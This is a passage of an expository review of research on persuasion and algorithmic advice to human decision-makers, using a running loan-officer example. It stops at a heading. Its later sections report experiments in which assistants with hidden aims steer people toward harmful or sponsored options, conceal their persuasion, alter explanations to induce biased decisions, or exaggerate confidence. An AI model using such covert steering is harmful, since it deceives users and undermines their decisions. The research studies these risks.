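### Is any way of updating safer in general?

Underreacting to evidence can make a person harder or easier to steer, depending on the problem. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the method of stretching a string over the designer's payoff graph still works for many kinds of biased updating, once the graph accounts for the bias. In a 2020 version of the paper, they compare pairs of such updating rules that always turn different correct posteriors into different beliefs. They prove that for any pair, including correct and conservative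 updating, some designers do better against one rule and some do better against the other.

For example, suppose an officer denies applicants whose chance of repaying she puts below 0.10, gives small loans from 0.10 and gives large loans from 0.60. The bank earns 1 from a small loan and 2 from a large one, plus 1 more if the borrower repays the large loan. The prior is again 0.25. Under the bank's best rule, 30% of applicants get large loans and the rest get small ones, whether the officer updates correctly (α = 1) or conservatively (α = 0.7). But the conservative officer needs stronger evidence to approve a large loan, so the applicants who get one have a 0.75 chance of repaying instead of 0.60. The bank therefore earns 1.525 per applicant with the conservative officer and 1.48 with the correct updater.

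This could not happen if the bank cared only about the officer's decisions. Any set of beliefs that a single message can produce in a conservative updater is also possible in a correct updater, so such a bank cannot gain from conservatism unless it sends more messages.

The effect of confirmation bias also depends on what the sender wants. *Persuasion of a confirmation-biased agent* (Zamboni, 2026) models a person who sometimes misreads evidence against what they already think likely. This bias can lead the sender to disclose more, which makes both sides better off, but only if the sender wants to push the person further in the direction they already lean. Zamboni also finds that even an uninformative experiment can persuade such a person.

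Sun (2024), in *Misinterpreted Persuasion*, finds that people who know they sometimes mistake one message for another, and allow for it, are no worse off, and the lost information hurts only the sender. People who are unaware of their mistakes decide worse, and the sender benefits. Suppose an officer unknowingly reads one red mark in ten as green under the original rule, which marks 300 repayers and 200 defaulters green. The officer then approves another 70 applicants, all of whom default.

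### Do people update as the theory assumes?

Tang and Ho tested this in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (2021) with 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns of red and blue balls. The computer chose an urn at random, drew a ball from it and showed the worker the colour. The worker knew what each urn contained and how likely the computer was to choose it, and earned three cents for guessing the urn correctly.

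The prior probability of Urn X was 0.4 for 199 workers and 0.2 for the other 201. Tang and Ho chose the contents of the urns so that a red ball led to the same eight posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups. Workers who updated correctly would have given the same answers in both groups and switched from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5. But the two groups answered differently at the same posterior, and the share choosing X rose gradually in an S-shaped curve.

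Tang and Ho fitted a model in which people's beliefs move part of the way from a reference belief to the correct posterior, and their choices are noisy. On data not used for fitting, the model's squared error was 0.042 in the group with the higher prior and 0.051 in the other group. A model in which people update correctly had an error of 0.123 in both groups. Both models allowed for some workers who guessed at random.

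Both Pan and colleagues and Chen, Lin and colleagues cite this experiment as support for the linear formula with α. It supports the formula less strongly than the fit suggests, because the workers reported guesses rather than beliefs, and the reference belief in the fitted model did not have to equal the prior. The experiment shows that people depart from correct updating, but it does not isolate how far they move from the prior.

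A sender who wanted people with the 0.4 prior to choose X would have done best with a red ball that implied a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, not the 0.5 that the standard theory recommends. Conservative updating would produce this result, but so would noise. In Tang and Ho's model of noisy choice, the share of people who choose X at a posterior of *p* is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(2*p* − 1)))

where a higher β means less noise. At a β of 3.5, one of the values that they use as an illustration, the sender's best posterior is about 0.70 even if everyone updates correctly. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study persuasion with this kind of noise, from people who choose at random (a β of 0) to people who always choose the best option (an infinite β).

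Tang and Ho warn that their results may depend on how they presented the evidence. In nearly all their questions, for example, Urn X contained only red balls. The workers also saw a computer's random draw, not advice from someone who wanted a particular answer.

### When the mistakes are small

A designer may not need to know which error a person makes if the error is small. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* considers people who may choose any option whose expected payoff is close to the best available. This assumption covers both small mistakes in updating beliefs and slightly noisy choices.

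In the loan example, suppose the officer may choose any option within 0.05 of the best payoff. An officer who always errs against the bank denies everyone up to a posterior of 0.65, but by making the green mark slightly stronger, the bank can still get almost 38.5% of applicants approved. An officer who always errs in the bank's favour approves applicants from a posterior of 0.55, which raises the limit to 45.5%. The standard answer of 41.7% is therefore a fair approximation in either case. But a conservative or overreacting officer stays within this tolerance only if α is between about 0.875 and 1.17, so the result is of little use for an officer with an α of 0.7.

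The general theorem requires, roughly, that every option be the single best one for the person in some situation. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and the bank earns money only from loans to them. The officer gets a penalty for each default but no reward for a good loan, so approving is never the officer's single best option. If the algorithm reveals who will repay, the officer is indifferent about approving those applicants, and the standard theory assumes that the officer sides with the bank. But the officer loses nothing by denying everyone, so the bank may get no loans approved, however it designs the advice.

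## What changes when the human knows something the algorithm does not?

A loan officer who meets an applicant may learn things that aren't in the file. Suppose an algorithm correctly gives each of 100 applicants a 0.8 chance of repaying, and the officer denies 30 of them. The officer may have learned in the interviews who was in trouble, may be prejudiced against some of the applicants, or may want better odds than the bank does. The decisions look the same under all three explanations, but steering the officer towards 100 approvals would correct the decisions if the cause was prejudice and discard useful knowledge if it was the interviews.

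Repayment records only partly show whether the officer decided well. If 63 of the 70 approved applicants repay, the officer chose better than chance, because random picks would have produced 56 repayments on average. That leaves 17 expected repayers among the 30 denied applicants, who therefore had an average repayment chance of 57%. Denying them was a mistake if the lender needs a 45% chance of repayment, but not if it needs 65%. In practice, the bank doesn't know the 57% figure, because it never sees whether the people it denied would have repaid.

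Someone who knows the officer's preferences and prior can rule out a few explanations for the officer's choices. For example, an officer with a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.60 who updates correctly can approve at most 41.7% of applicants. An officer who approves half of them must therefore be making mistakes, while one who approves 30% might not be. *Revealed Information* (2024) works out when some unseen information could explain a person's choices.

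### Telling mistakes from knowledge

Researchers usually don't know the decision-maker's preferences either. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) studied what they can still learn from decisions such as those of New York City judges, who predict whether a defendant will miss court if released. A judge could have a different risk threshold for every type of defendant, and everyone the judge detained might have been certain to miss court. Researchers generally can't show that the judge made a mistake unless they can rule out both possibilities.

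Rambachan therefore requires that some recorded characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. There must also be informative limits on how often the detained defendants would have missed court if released.

The test works because a judge who detains everyone above a certain risk releases only people below it. If two groups of defendants face the same threshold, those released from one group cannot miss court more often than those detained from the other would have if released. If they do, the judge has misranked the groups, and no private information can explain the difference.

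Random assignment of cases to judges can set limits on how many detained people would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a group, and 20% of those released miss court, which is 18% of the whole group. The detained 10% could add at most 10 percentage points, so the group's overall rate is between 18% and 28%. A strict judge with similar cases releases only 60%, and 10% of those miss court, which accounts for 6 points. The remaining 12 to 22 points must come from the 40% whom the strict judge detained, so between 30% and 55% of them would have missed court. If the strict judge also releases people from another group who miss court 60% of the time, the judge has misranked them, because they were more likely to miss court than the people detained.

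Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges saw too little difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. A judge could also fail the test by caring directly about a characteristic that Rambachan assumed judges use only for prediction, but the finding held under several versions of that assumption.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made mistakes. Replacing them only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk did at least as well as the existing system, and improved the worst-case outcome by up to 20%. Replacing them for every defendant could make the worst-case outcome up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily detention is weighed against missed court dates.

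### When to hand over the decision

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) drops the assumption, made in Xu's earlier work with Dean, that the officer knows nothing the algorithm does not. The designer commits to a prediction rule and, after seeing each prediction, either decides the case or hands it to a person who has private information but may not share the designer's goals. Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a similar arrangement, in which the highest risk scores trigger an automatic response and a social worker decides the other cases.

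Suppose the bank wants to approve anyone with at least a 0.45 chance of repaying, and the officer wants at least 0.65. Applicants between these two thresholds are in a zone of disagreement. The officer also interviews each applicant and gets a good or bad impression, which is right for 70% of repayers and 70% of defaulters.

If the algorithm predicts 0.5, a good interview raises the chance to 0.7 and a bad one lowers it to 0.3. The bank and the officer would agree on what to do in each case, so the bank gains by letting the officer use the interview. If the prediction is 0.8, the chance is 0.90 after a good interview and 0.63 after a bad one. The officer denies applicants at 0.63, but the bank would approve them even if it knew about the interview, so letting the officer decide hurts the bank.

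Xu's Proposition 1 states this generally: handing over strictly helps the designer exactly when one of the person's two possible posteriors is below the zone of disagreement and the other is above it. The posteriors must therefore be further apart than the zone is wide (Corollary 2), but this is not sufficient. At a prediction of 0.8, they are 0.27 apart and the zone is 0.20 wide, but handing over does not strictly help because the lower posterior falls inside the zone.

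| Algorithm's prediction | What the officer would do | Effect on the bank of handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Deny everyone | None |
| 0.44 to 0.66 | Follow the interview | Gain |
| 0.66 to 0.81 | Follow the interview | Loss |
| Above 0.81 | Approve everyone | None |

A better-informed officer can be worse for the bank. Suppose the algorithm predicts a 0.8 chance of repayment. An officer whose impressions are right only 55% of the time approves everyone, as the bank wants. An officer who is right 70% of the time denies some applicants whom the bank would approve. At 90% accuracy, a bad interview lowers the chance of repayment to 0.31, and the bank would also deny the applicant. Xu proves that extra private information can hurt a designer who has to hand over the decision, but not one who can choose to keep it.

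### Why the most accurate algorithm may not be the best

Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the best algorithm can sort them into 250 with a 0.8 chance of repaying and 750 with a 0.4 chance. The bank itself approves the stronger group. In the weaker group, even a good interview raises an applicant's chance only to 0.61, so the officer denies all 750 regardless of how their interviews go.

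Without the algorithm, the officer would start from 0.5 and approve everyone who interviewed well. The bank can do better still by making the algorithm less precise. If the bank moves 91 randomly chosen applicants from the stronger group to the weaker one, the weaker group's average rises to 0.443. A good interview then raises an applicant in that group to exactly 0.65, and the officer approves.

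In the table, the bank gains 0.55 points for each repaid loan and loses 0.45 for each default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.45. The last column scores the same loans by the officer's threshold, with a gain of 0.35 points for each repaid loan and a loss of 0.65 for each default.

| Arrangement | Loans approved | Loans repaid | Bank's points | Officer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
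| No algorithm, officer decides | 500 | 350 | 125 | 25 |
| Most accurate algorithm, bank chooses who decides | 250 | 200 | 88 | 38 |
| Most accurate algorithm, officer always decides | 155 | 140 | 70 | 39 |
| Blurred algorithm, bank chooses who decides | 560 | 388 | 136 | 24 |

Xu's Proposition 8 gives the condition under which blurring helps the designer. The designer's payoff jumps at the prediction where a good private signal is just enough to persuade the person, here 0.443. If the most accurate algorithm's lower prediction is slightly below that threshold, the designer does better by raising it to the threshold and leaving the higher prediction unchanged. If the algorithm could sort applicants into predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, the bank would earn 225 points by using it at full accuracy, and blurring would only reduce its earnings.

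Two popular safeguards can therefore backfire. Proposition 9 shows that for some predictions, requiring a human decision is worse for the designer than having none. Proposition 10 shows that for some priors and some limits on accuracy, having no algorithm is better than having the most accurate one. Xu connects Proposition 9 to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In the model, this requirement is a duty to hand over every decision, but oversight could also mean having the power to intervene.

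"Worse" here means worse for the designer. By the officer's standard, the order in the table reverses, with the mandatory human decision first and the blurred algorithm last.

Propositions 9 and 10 hold only if the two thresholds differ and the private signal can be wrong. They show that harmful cases exist but don't show how common they are. The model also assumes two possible facts, two actions, two possible predictions, and two possible private signals. It assumes that the officer updates their beliefs correctly, and that the designer and the officer know each other's preferences and how accurate the private signal is. The algorithm's accuracy must also be limited, because a designer with a perfect algorithm would never need the officer.

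Real people may misjudge how much they know. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information rather than underrated the AI. Suppose the officer's impressions are right 70% of the time, but the officer believes the figure is 90%. If the algorithm predicts a 0.9 chance of repayment and the interview goes badly, the true chance is 0.79, but the officer puts it at 0.50 and denies a loan that meets even the officer's own standard.

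### Learning what the person knows

A bank may be able to find out how much its officers learn in interviews. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a designer who commits to a reporting rule for each case and then sees only the person's yes-or-no decision and the truth about the case.

The bank could try green marks of different strengths on the officer above. If a mark implies less than a 0.443 chance of repayment, the officer approves nobody. Between 0.443 and 0.81, the officer approves 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters, and above 0.81, everyone. Each jump in approvals corresponds to one possible impression from the interview. From the size of the jump, the bank can tell how often repayers and defaulters make that impression, and then work out how strong its own evidence has to be.

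The bank's total loss over *T* cases, compared with a designer who knew the private source from the start, grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(3/4), so the bank needs about 16 times as many cases to halve its average loss per case. Learning is much slower here than in Pan and colleagues' problem, where the officer's only information came from the bank and the total loss grew as log log *T*.

The method also requires the designer to learn the truth about every case, which a lender cannot do for the applicants it denies. The person must update their beliefs correctly. The person's private source of information must stay the same across cases and, given the truth, be independent of the designer's message. Even after the designer has seen enough cases, computing the final reporting rule can take exponential time.

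### Choosing which facts to show

An algorithm can point to a few facts in a long file instead of recommending a decision, and let the person combine them with what they already know. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyzes this for a designer and a reader who want the same thing. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm chose them.

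A sophisticated reader can learn a lot from which fact the algorithm chooses to show. Suppose a file records whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have savings, and the algorithm may show only one of these facts. If it shows the job when the answers are both yes or both no, and the savings when they differ, a reader who knows the rule can always work out both, while a naive reader learns one and has to guess the other.

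Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for either type of reader can do arbitrarily badly with the other. In one of their examples, the first fact is worth 0 or 1, the second is worth 0 or a large odd number, and the reader has to estimate both. When that number is 9, a rule that reveals both values to a sophisticated reader leaves a naive one with an average squared error of 10.25. Always showing the second fact would reduce that error to 0.25. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even if the algorithm can show only one fact. This means that no known method is fast in every case. For naive readers, the problem is manageable as long as the algorithm shows few facts.

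More facts can mislead a naive officer. Suppose each applicant has a bad debt, a recent job loss or neither, with probability 1/3 each. If an applicant has neither, telling the officer that there is no bad debt raises the officer's estimate of a job loss from 1/3 to 1/2. The officer's total squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.25, so showing nothing would have been better.

Guo and Spiess tested their methods on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, using a simulated naive reader who estimates each home's value and other characteristics. They scaled the errors so that showing no facts gave an error of 1. Showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 0.39, as did showing a single fact chosen for each home. Showing ten facts chosen for each home reduced it to 0.16, compared with 0.24 for showing all 43. But the algorithm could choose facts that led the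 reader to the right answer because it knew each home's reported value, whereas a real algorithm would have only an estimate.

A designer with other aims could use the same technique. A bank could raise or lower a naive officer's estimate while showing only true facts from the file. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a misaligned designer could deceive this way by leaving out the most relevant facts.

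### Changing the person as well as the advice

A bank can also train or supervise its officers to make decisions closer to the ones it wants. This goes beyond influence by recommendation alone, but it affects the value of the recommendations. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) models a designer who can pay both for information and for lowering the person's threshold in a particular case. The person in this model has no private information.

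The designer should either leave the person alone or intervene just enough to change the decision. If the evidence puts an applicant at 0.60, an officer with a threshold of 0.65 needs only a small push, and the bank gains 0.15 points from the approval. At 0.50 the officer needs a larger push and the bank gains only 0.05, so it may not intervene. At 0.70 the officer approves without a push.

Management can replace information or make it more valuable, depending on what management costs and on the evidence. If management costs little, the bank can get the decisions it wants without strong evidence. But evidence that puts an applicant at 0.60 is useless to the bank if the officer will still deny the loan, and management makes that evidence useful. Ozbek also shows that choosing how much to intervene after seeing the evidence is at least as good for the designer as fixing the level in advance.

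### Recommendations that complement human knowledge

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, start from what the person would decide without the algorithm. In their framework, the algorithm recommends yes or no, or makes no recommendation. A recommendation affects the outcome only when the person follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. The designer should therefore consider what happens in those cases, rather than what decision would be best on average across all the cases the algorithm cannot tell apart.

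They tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each person decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants and could see only the role each had applied for. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The algorithm could see only a personality type, from A to E. All participants could look at a chart showing how role and type together determined who was good.

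An algorithm designed to be right as often as possible recommended hiring every type except A. Most type E applicants were good, but only because the group included engineers, whom people would tend to hire anyway. Outside engineering, most of them were bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended against type E. By itself it would have been right 72% of the time instead of 76%, but it led to better human decisions:

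| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Most accurate, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

People often overrode the complementary algorithm when it recommended against an engineer, and they were right to. The version that gave no recommendation for types B and C would have been best for a perfectly rational person, but in the experiment its results were not significantly different from those of the simpler complementary rule. Designing the algorithm was easy in this game because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what the participants could see and which applicants were good.

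*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) finds a similar gap when people choose which cases to hand to an algorithm. The algorithm that works best with a person can be arbitrarily better in that role than the one that works best alone, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers who don't know what the person sees base recommendations on the mistakes people made when deciding without help. The algorithm recommends hiring a type of applicant if most of the applicants of that type whom people rejected were good, recommends against hiring if most of those they hired were bad, and otherwise makes no recommendation. When both kinds of error are equally bad, this rule gives the best guaranteed result under three assumptions: recommendations never push people in the opposite direction, people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would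 otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right, and decisions made without a recommendation get no worse.

A rule with this guarantee can still miss the best recommendation. In the hiring game, 53% of the type E applicants whom unaided people rejected were good, so this rule would recommend hiring type E, even though the opposite recommendation worked best. The data would support the better recommendation only if people were roughly four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

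The rule also requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have turned out. A designer can avoid this requirement by randomly assigning several recommendation rules and comparing the results for each type of case, but only if people respond to a given recommendation the same way whichever rule produced it.

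## Does advice adjusted to human error improve decisions, and do people notice?

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* describes an experiment that tested whether exaggerating an algorithm's confidence improves people's decisions. Some participants saw the algorithm's actual confidence, and others saw an exaggerated version. The experiment used four kinds of question: which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and which income group a person in census data belonged to. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show both their answer and how sure they were. Then they saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move the pointer again.

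The researchers made the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers but presented it as an AI's. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. It was roughly calibrated, so when it showed 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time.

### Overstating the advice's confidence

To learn how people respond to advice, the researchers first collected answers from 246 people, with 49 to 79 on each task. People left their first answer alone about half the time, so the researchers modelled the response in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both use the person's first answer, the advice and background facts such as age and education. On data not used for fitting, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

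The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the modelled people's final answers as good as possible. They limited the search to straight lines in log odds:

displayed log odds = α × honest log odds + β

The log odds are those of whichever answer the advice favours, and neither α nor β can be negative, so the adjustment never reverses the advice. Xu and Dean's designer also stretches the log odds to offset a person's tendency to shrink them. The β term is included because people also ignore advice that looks unsure. If β is 1, for example, the advice never looks less than 73% confident. The fitted rule had a large β and overstated the advice's confidence.

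For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person either honest or overstated advice. Overstated advice led to more accurate final answers, and more confidence in the right answer, on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same rule, without refitting it, on 50 people in the United Kingdom for each of two tasks. Accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with overstated advice on the paintings, 1.7 points higher on the cities and 5.2 points higher overall. In the combined American and British data, the improvements in accuracy (p = 0.009) and confidence (p < 0.001) were statistically significant.

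### Why did the exaggeration help?

The gains were larger where the advice was better. The advice was right about 90% of the time on the paintings and 87% on the cities, but only 78% on the other two tasks. People working alone were right 64% of the time on the paintings, so they do better by following the advice more often, whether or not they misread probabilities.

Another experiment with 100 people on the painting task supports this simpler explanation. Some participants saw the advice's actual confidence, and some saw the fitted exaggeration. The rest saw a marker that was always the same distance from the middle of the scale, so it did not show how confident the advice was.

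| Confidence shown | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|
| Honest | 19.0 points |
| Overstated by the fitted rule | 28.5 points |
| Always halfway to certainty | 26.5 points |
| Always almost certain | 29.1 points |

These figures adjust for differences in people's first answers. With about 25 people in each group, the differences among the last three rows are too small to be reliable. But a marker that always looked almost certain worked as well as a rule fitted to hundreds of people. The experiments are good evidence that people follow a better adviser too little and can gain from being pushed towards its advice, but weaker evidence that the fitted rule corrected the way people read probabilities.

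Overstated confidence also worsens people's probability estimates, which accuracy figures don't measure. Suppose the advice is right 70% of the time but shows 90% confidence. A person who adopts 0.9 as their estimate has an average squared error of 0.25, the same as someone who says 0.5 every time. Adopting 0.7 would lower the error to 0.21. The difference matters little to someone who only has to pick an answer, but a loan officer who sets an interest rate needs an accurate probability.

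The researchers acknowledge that their AI "can mislead the user" and say the method isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had no chance to discover that advice showing 90% confidence was wrong more than 10% of the time.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A designer can leave the recommendation unaltered and choose when to show it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of their pretrial release. After the worker's first estimate for a defendant, a program either showed or withheld the algorithm's risk score. Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 earlier human estimates to identify cases in which the algorithm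 was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

They compared this arrangement with four others. The accuracy score is again the Brier score, where higher is better. The last column shows how far people moved towards the advice when they saw it.

| When people saw the score | Accuracy score | Movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 77% |
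| Always | 0.770 | 32% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 81% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 79% |

The last arrangement is an upper limit, since it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Showing the score at random times led to less accurate decisions than showing it every time, so showing it less often was not enough to improve accuracy. But people who saw less advice followed it much more closely. Among the workers who received advice at random times, those who happened to receive less also gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they note that other differences between the groups may also have contributed.

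Selective advice also helped people keep some of their own strengths. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its scores almost never did either. With selective advice, people still predicted zero in 11% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their average prediction.

Whether the overall result is an improvement depends on which errors matter. When Noti and Chen treated estimates above 30% as high risk, people given selective advice wrongly rated 23% of harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court worried mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

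Noti and Chen kept the risk score separate from the program that decided when to show it, so that the score would not be biased to influence people. But a designer with other aims could influence people just by choosing when to show the score. For example, a loan officer might estimate 0.6 for each of two applicants, while the algorithm's unaltered estimates are 0.8 and 0.4. A bank that wants to lend more shows only the 0.8. If the officer moves 80% of the way towards any advice they see, they raise their estimate for the first applicant to 0.76 and stay at 0.6 for the second. Their average rises from 0.60 to 0.68, although the algorithm's two estimates average 0.60 and the officer saw no false number. An officer who knew the bank's policy could infer that the algorithm's estimate was unfavorable whenever it was not shown.

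### One model of behaviour, two aims

Many decision aids also explain their recommendations, for instance by showing how much each fact in a file counted for or against the recommendation. Li and Yin (2024) asked whether a designer could steer people by altering these explanations without changing the recommendation, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

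In Li and Yin's four tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin trained a model on earlier participants' responses to predict a person's decision from the facts, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. They then used the model to find explanations that would make a target decision more likely. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation overall.

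In the adversarial version, the target decisions were set by group membership, regardless of the truth. For example, the target was "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman, or "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. In the benign version, the targets came from a statistical method that combines people's unaided answers with the AI's recommendations and is usually more accurate than either.

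| Task | People who saw standard explanations | Adversarial version | Benign version | Did unfairness rise? | Did accuracy rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 151 | 82 | 77 | Yes | Yes |
| Reoffending | 160 | 92 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Biased text | 119 | 71 | 69 | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic text | 173 | 65 | 46 | Marginally | No |

Li and Yin measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in two error rates, wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers. Adversarial explanations widened the gap in wrong "yes" answers for income and reoffending, and marginally for toxic text. They widened the gap in wrong "no" answers for biased text, so they had an effect in every task, though not on both measures. Benign explanations didn't improve accuracy on toxic text, perhaps because people given standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

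The two versions used the same behaviour model and search procedure and differed only in the list of target decisions. A bank that collects data on its officers to correct their mistakes will therefore also have what it needs to make them treat some applicants worse.

Participants rated the altered explanations about the same as the standard ones for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. But the ratings don't prove that the changes were undetectable, because no one asked participants to look for tampering, and each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

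### When the designer controls events as well

In another early demonstration, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to push people's choices towards a goal in three simple tasks without giving advice. They first fitted a neural network to records of how people normally behaved in each task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and tested it on real people.

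In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square and could control only when each reward was available. People still chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early on, and once a person had settled on it, made the other square's rewards available when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

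The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a ten-round investment game. A person decided how much of 20 units to hand over, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the adversary determined how much to return. As in Li and Yin's study, the same method was used for opposite purposes. One version of the adversary, which played 209 people, was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. Another version, which played 155 people, was designed to equalize earnings. It produced a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either the first version or random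 repayments did.

An accurate model of the person mattered a great deal. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square task against a standard learning formula instead of human data. This adversary got the formula to choose the preferred square 73% of the time, but succeeded only 58% of the time in a simulation based on human data. A designer takes the same risk by adjusting recommendations with a wrong model of how people respond to them.

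*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, studies the same kinds of choice and self-control tasks with much smaller networks that are easier to interpret. It finds that adversaries of this type change the preference that people drift towards when no reward arrives, rather than nudging each choice separately.

These adversaries controlled rewards, the order of events and repayments, which is a stronger form of influence than advice. A bank that used this method on its officers would change their bonuses or the order of their files. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of what recommendations alone could do.

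### Assistants with a hidden aim

More recent experiments use conversational assistants. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people considered hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

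One group talked to a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third group's assistant also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
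| Moved to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for two of the financial results (35.8% instead of 28.3%, and 62.3% instead of 61.4%), but the gap is large either way.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, since the list of tactics added little. But even the assistant without the list had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them, which gave it far more to work with than a recommendation alone.

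The largest of the newer experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), separates recommending from persuading. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book that they expected to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so uninfluenced readers would choose one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of these answers that were right, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

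| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

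The neutral chatbot, the closest of these to a plain recommendation, had little influence. The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books, matched their pitch to the reader and discouraged people from choosing the others. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. The result was similar for all five language models in the experiment.

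The choice was easy to sway because the books were all popular and the stakes were low. A loan officer who has to answer for a default may be harder to persuade. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 instead of their book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep the book as anyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower.

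Some studies measure beliefs instead of choices. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with an assistant. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, some had a benevolent one and some had none. People's agreement with a related statement changed by an average of about 16 points out of 100. But this figure counts movement in both directions and includes conversations without a hidden aim, so it doesn't measure how well the assistants steered people.

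Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict how much each person's belief would change, given the conversation and the starting belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance, but the typical error was about 20 points, nearly as large as the spread of the actual changes. A designer who relied on such predictions would often misjudge an individual.

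### Noticing and resisting

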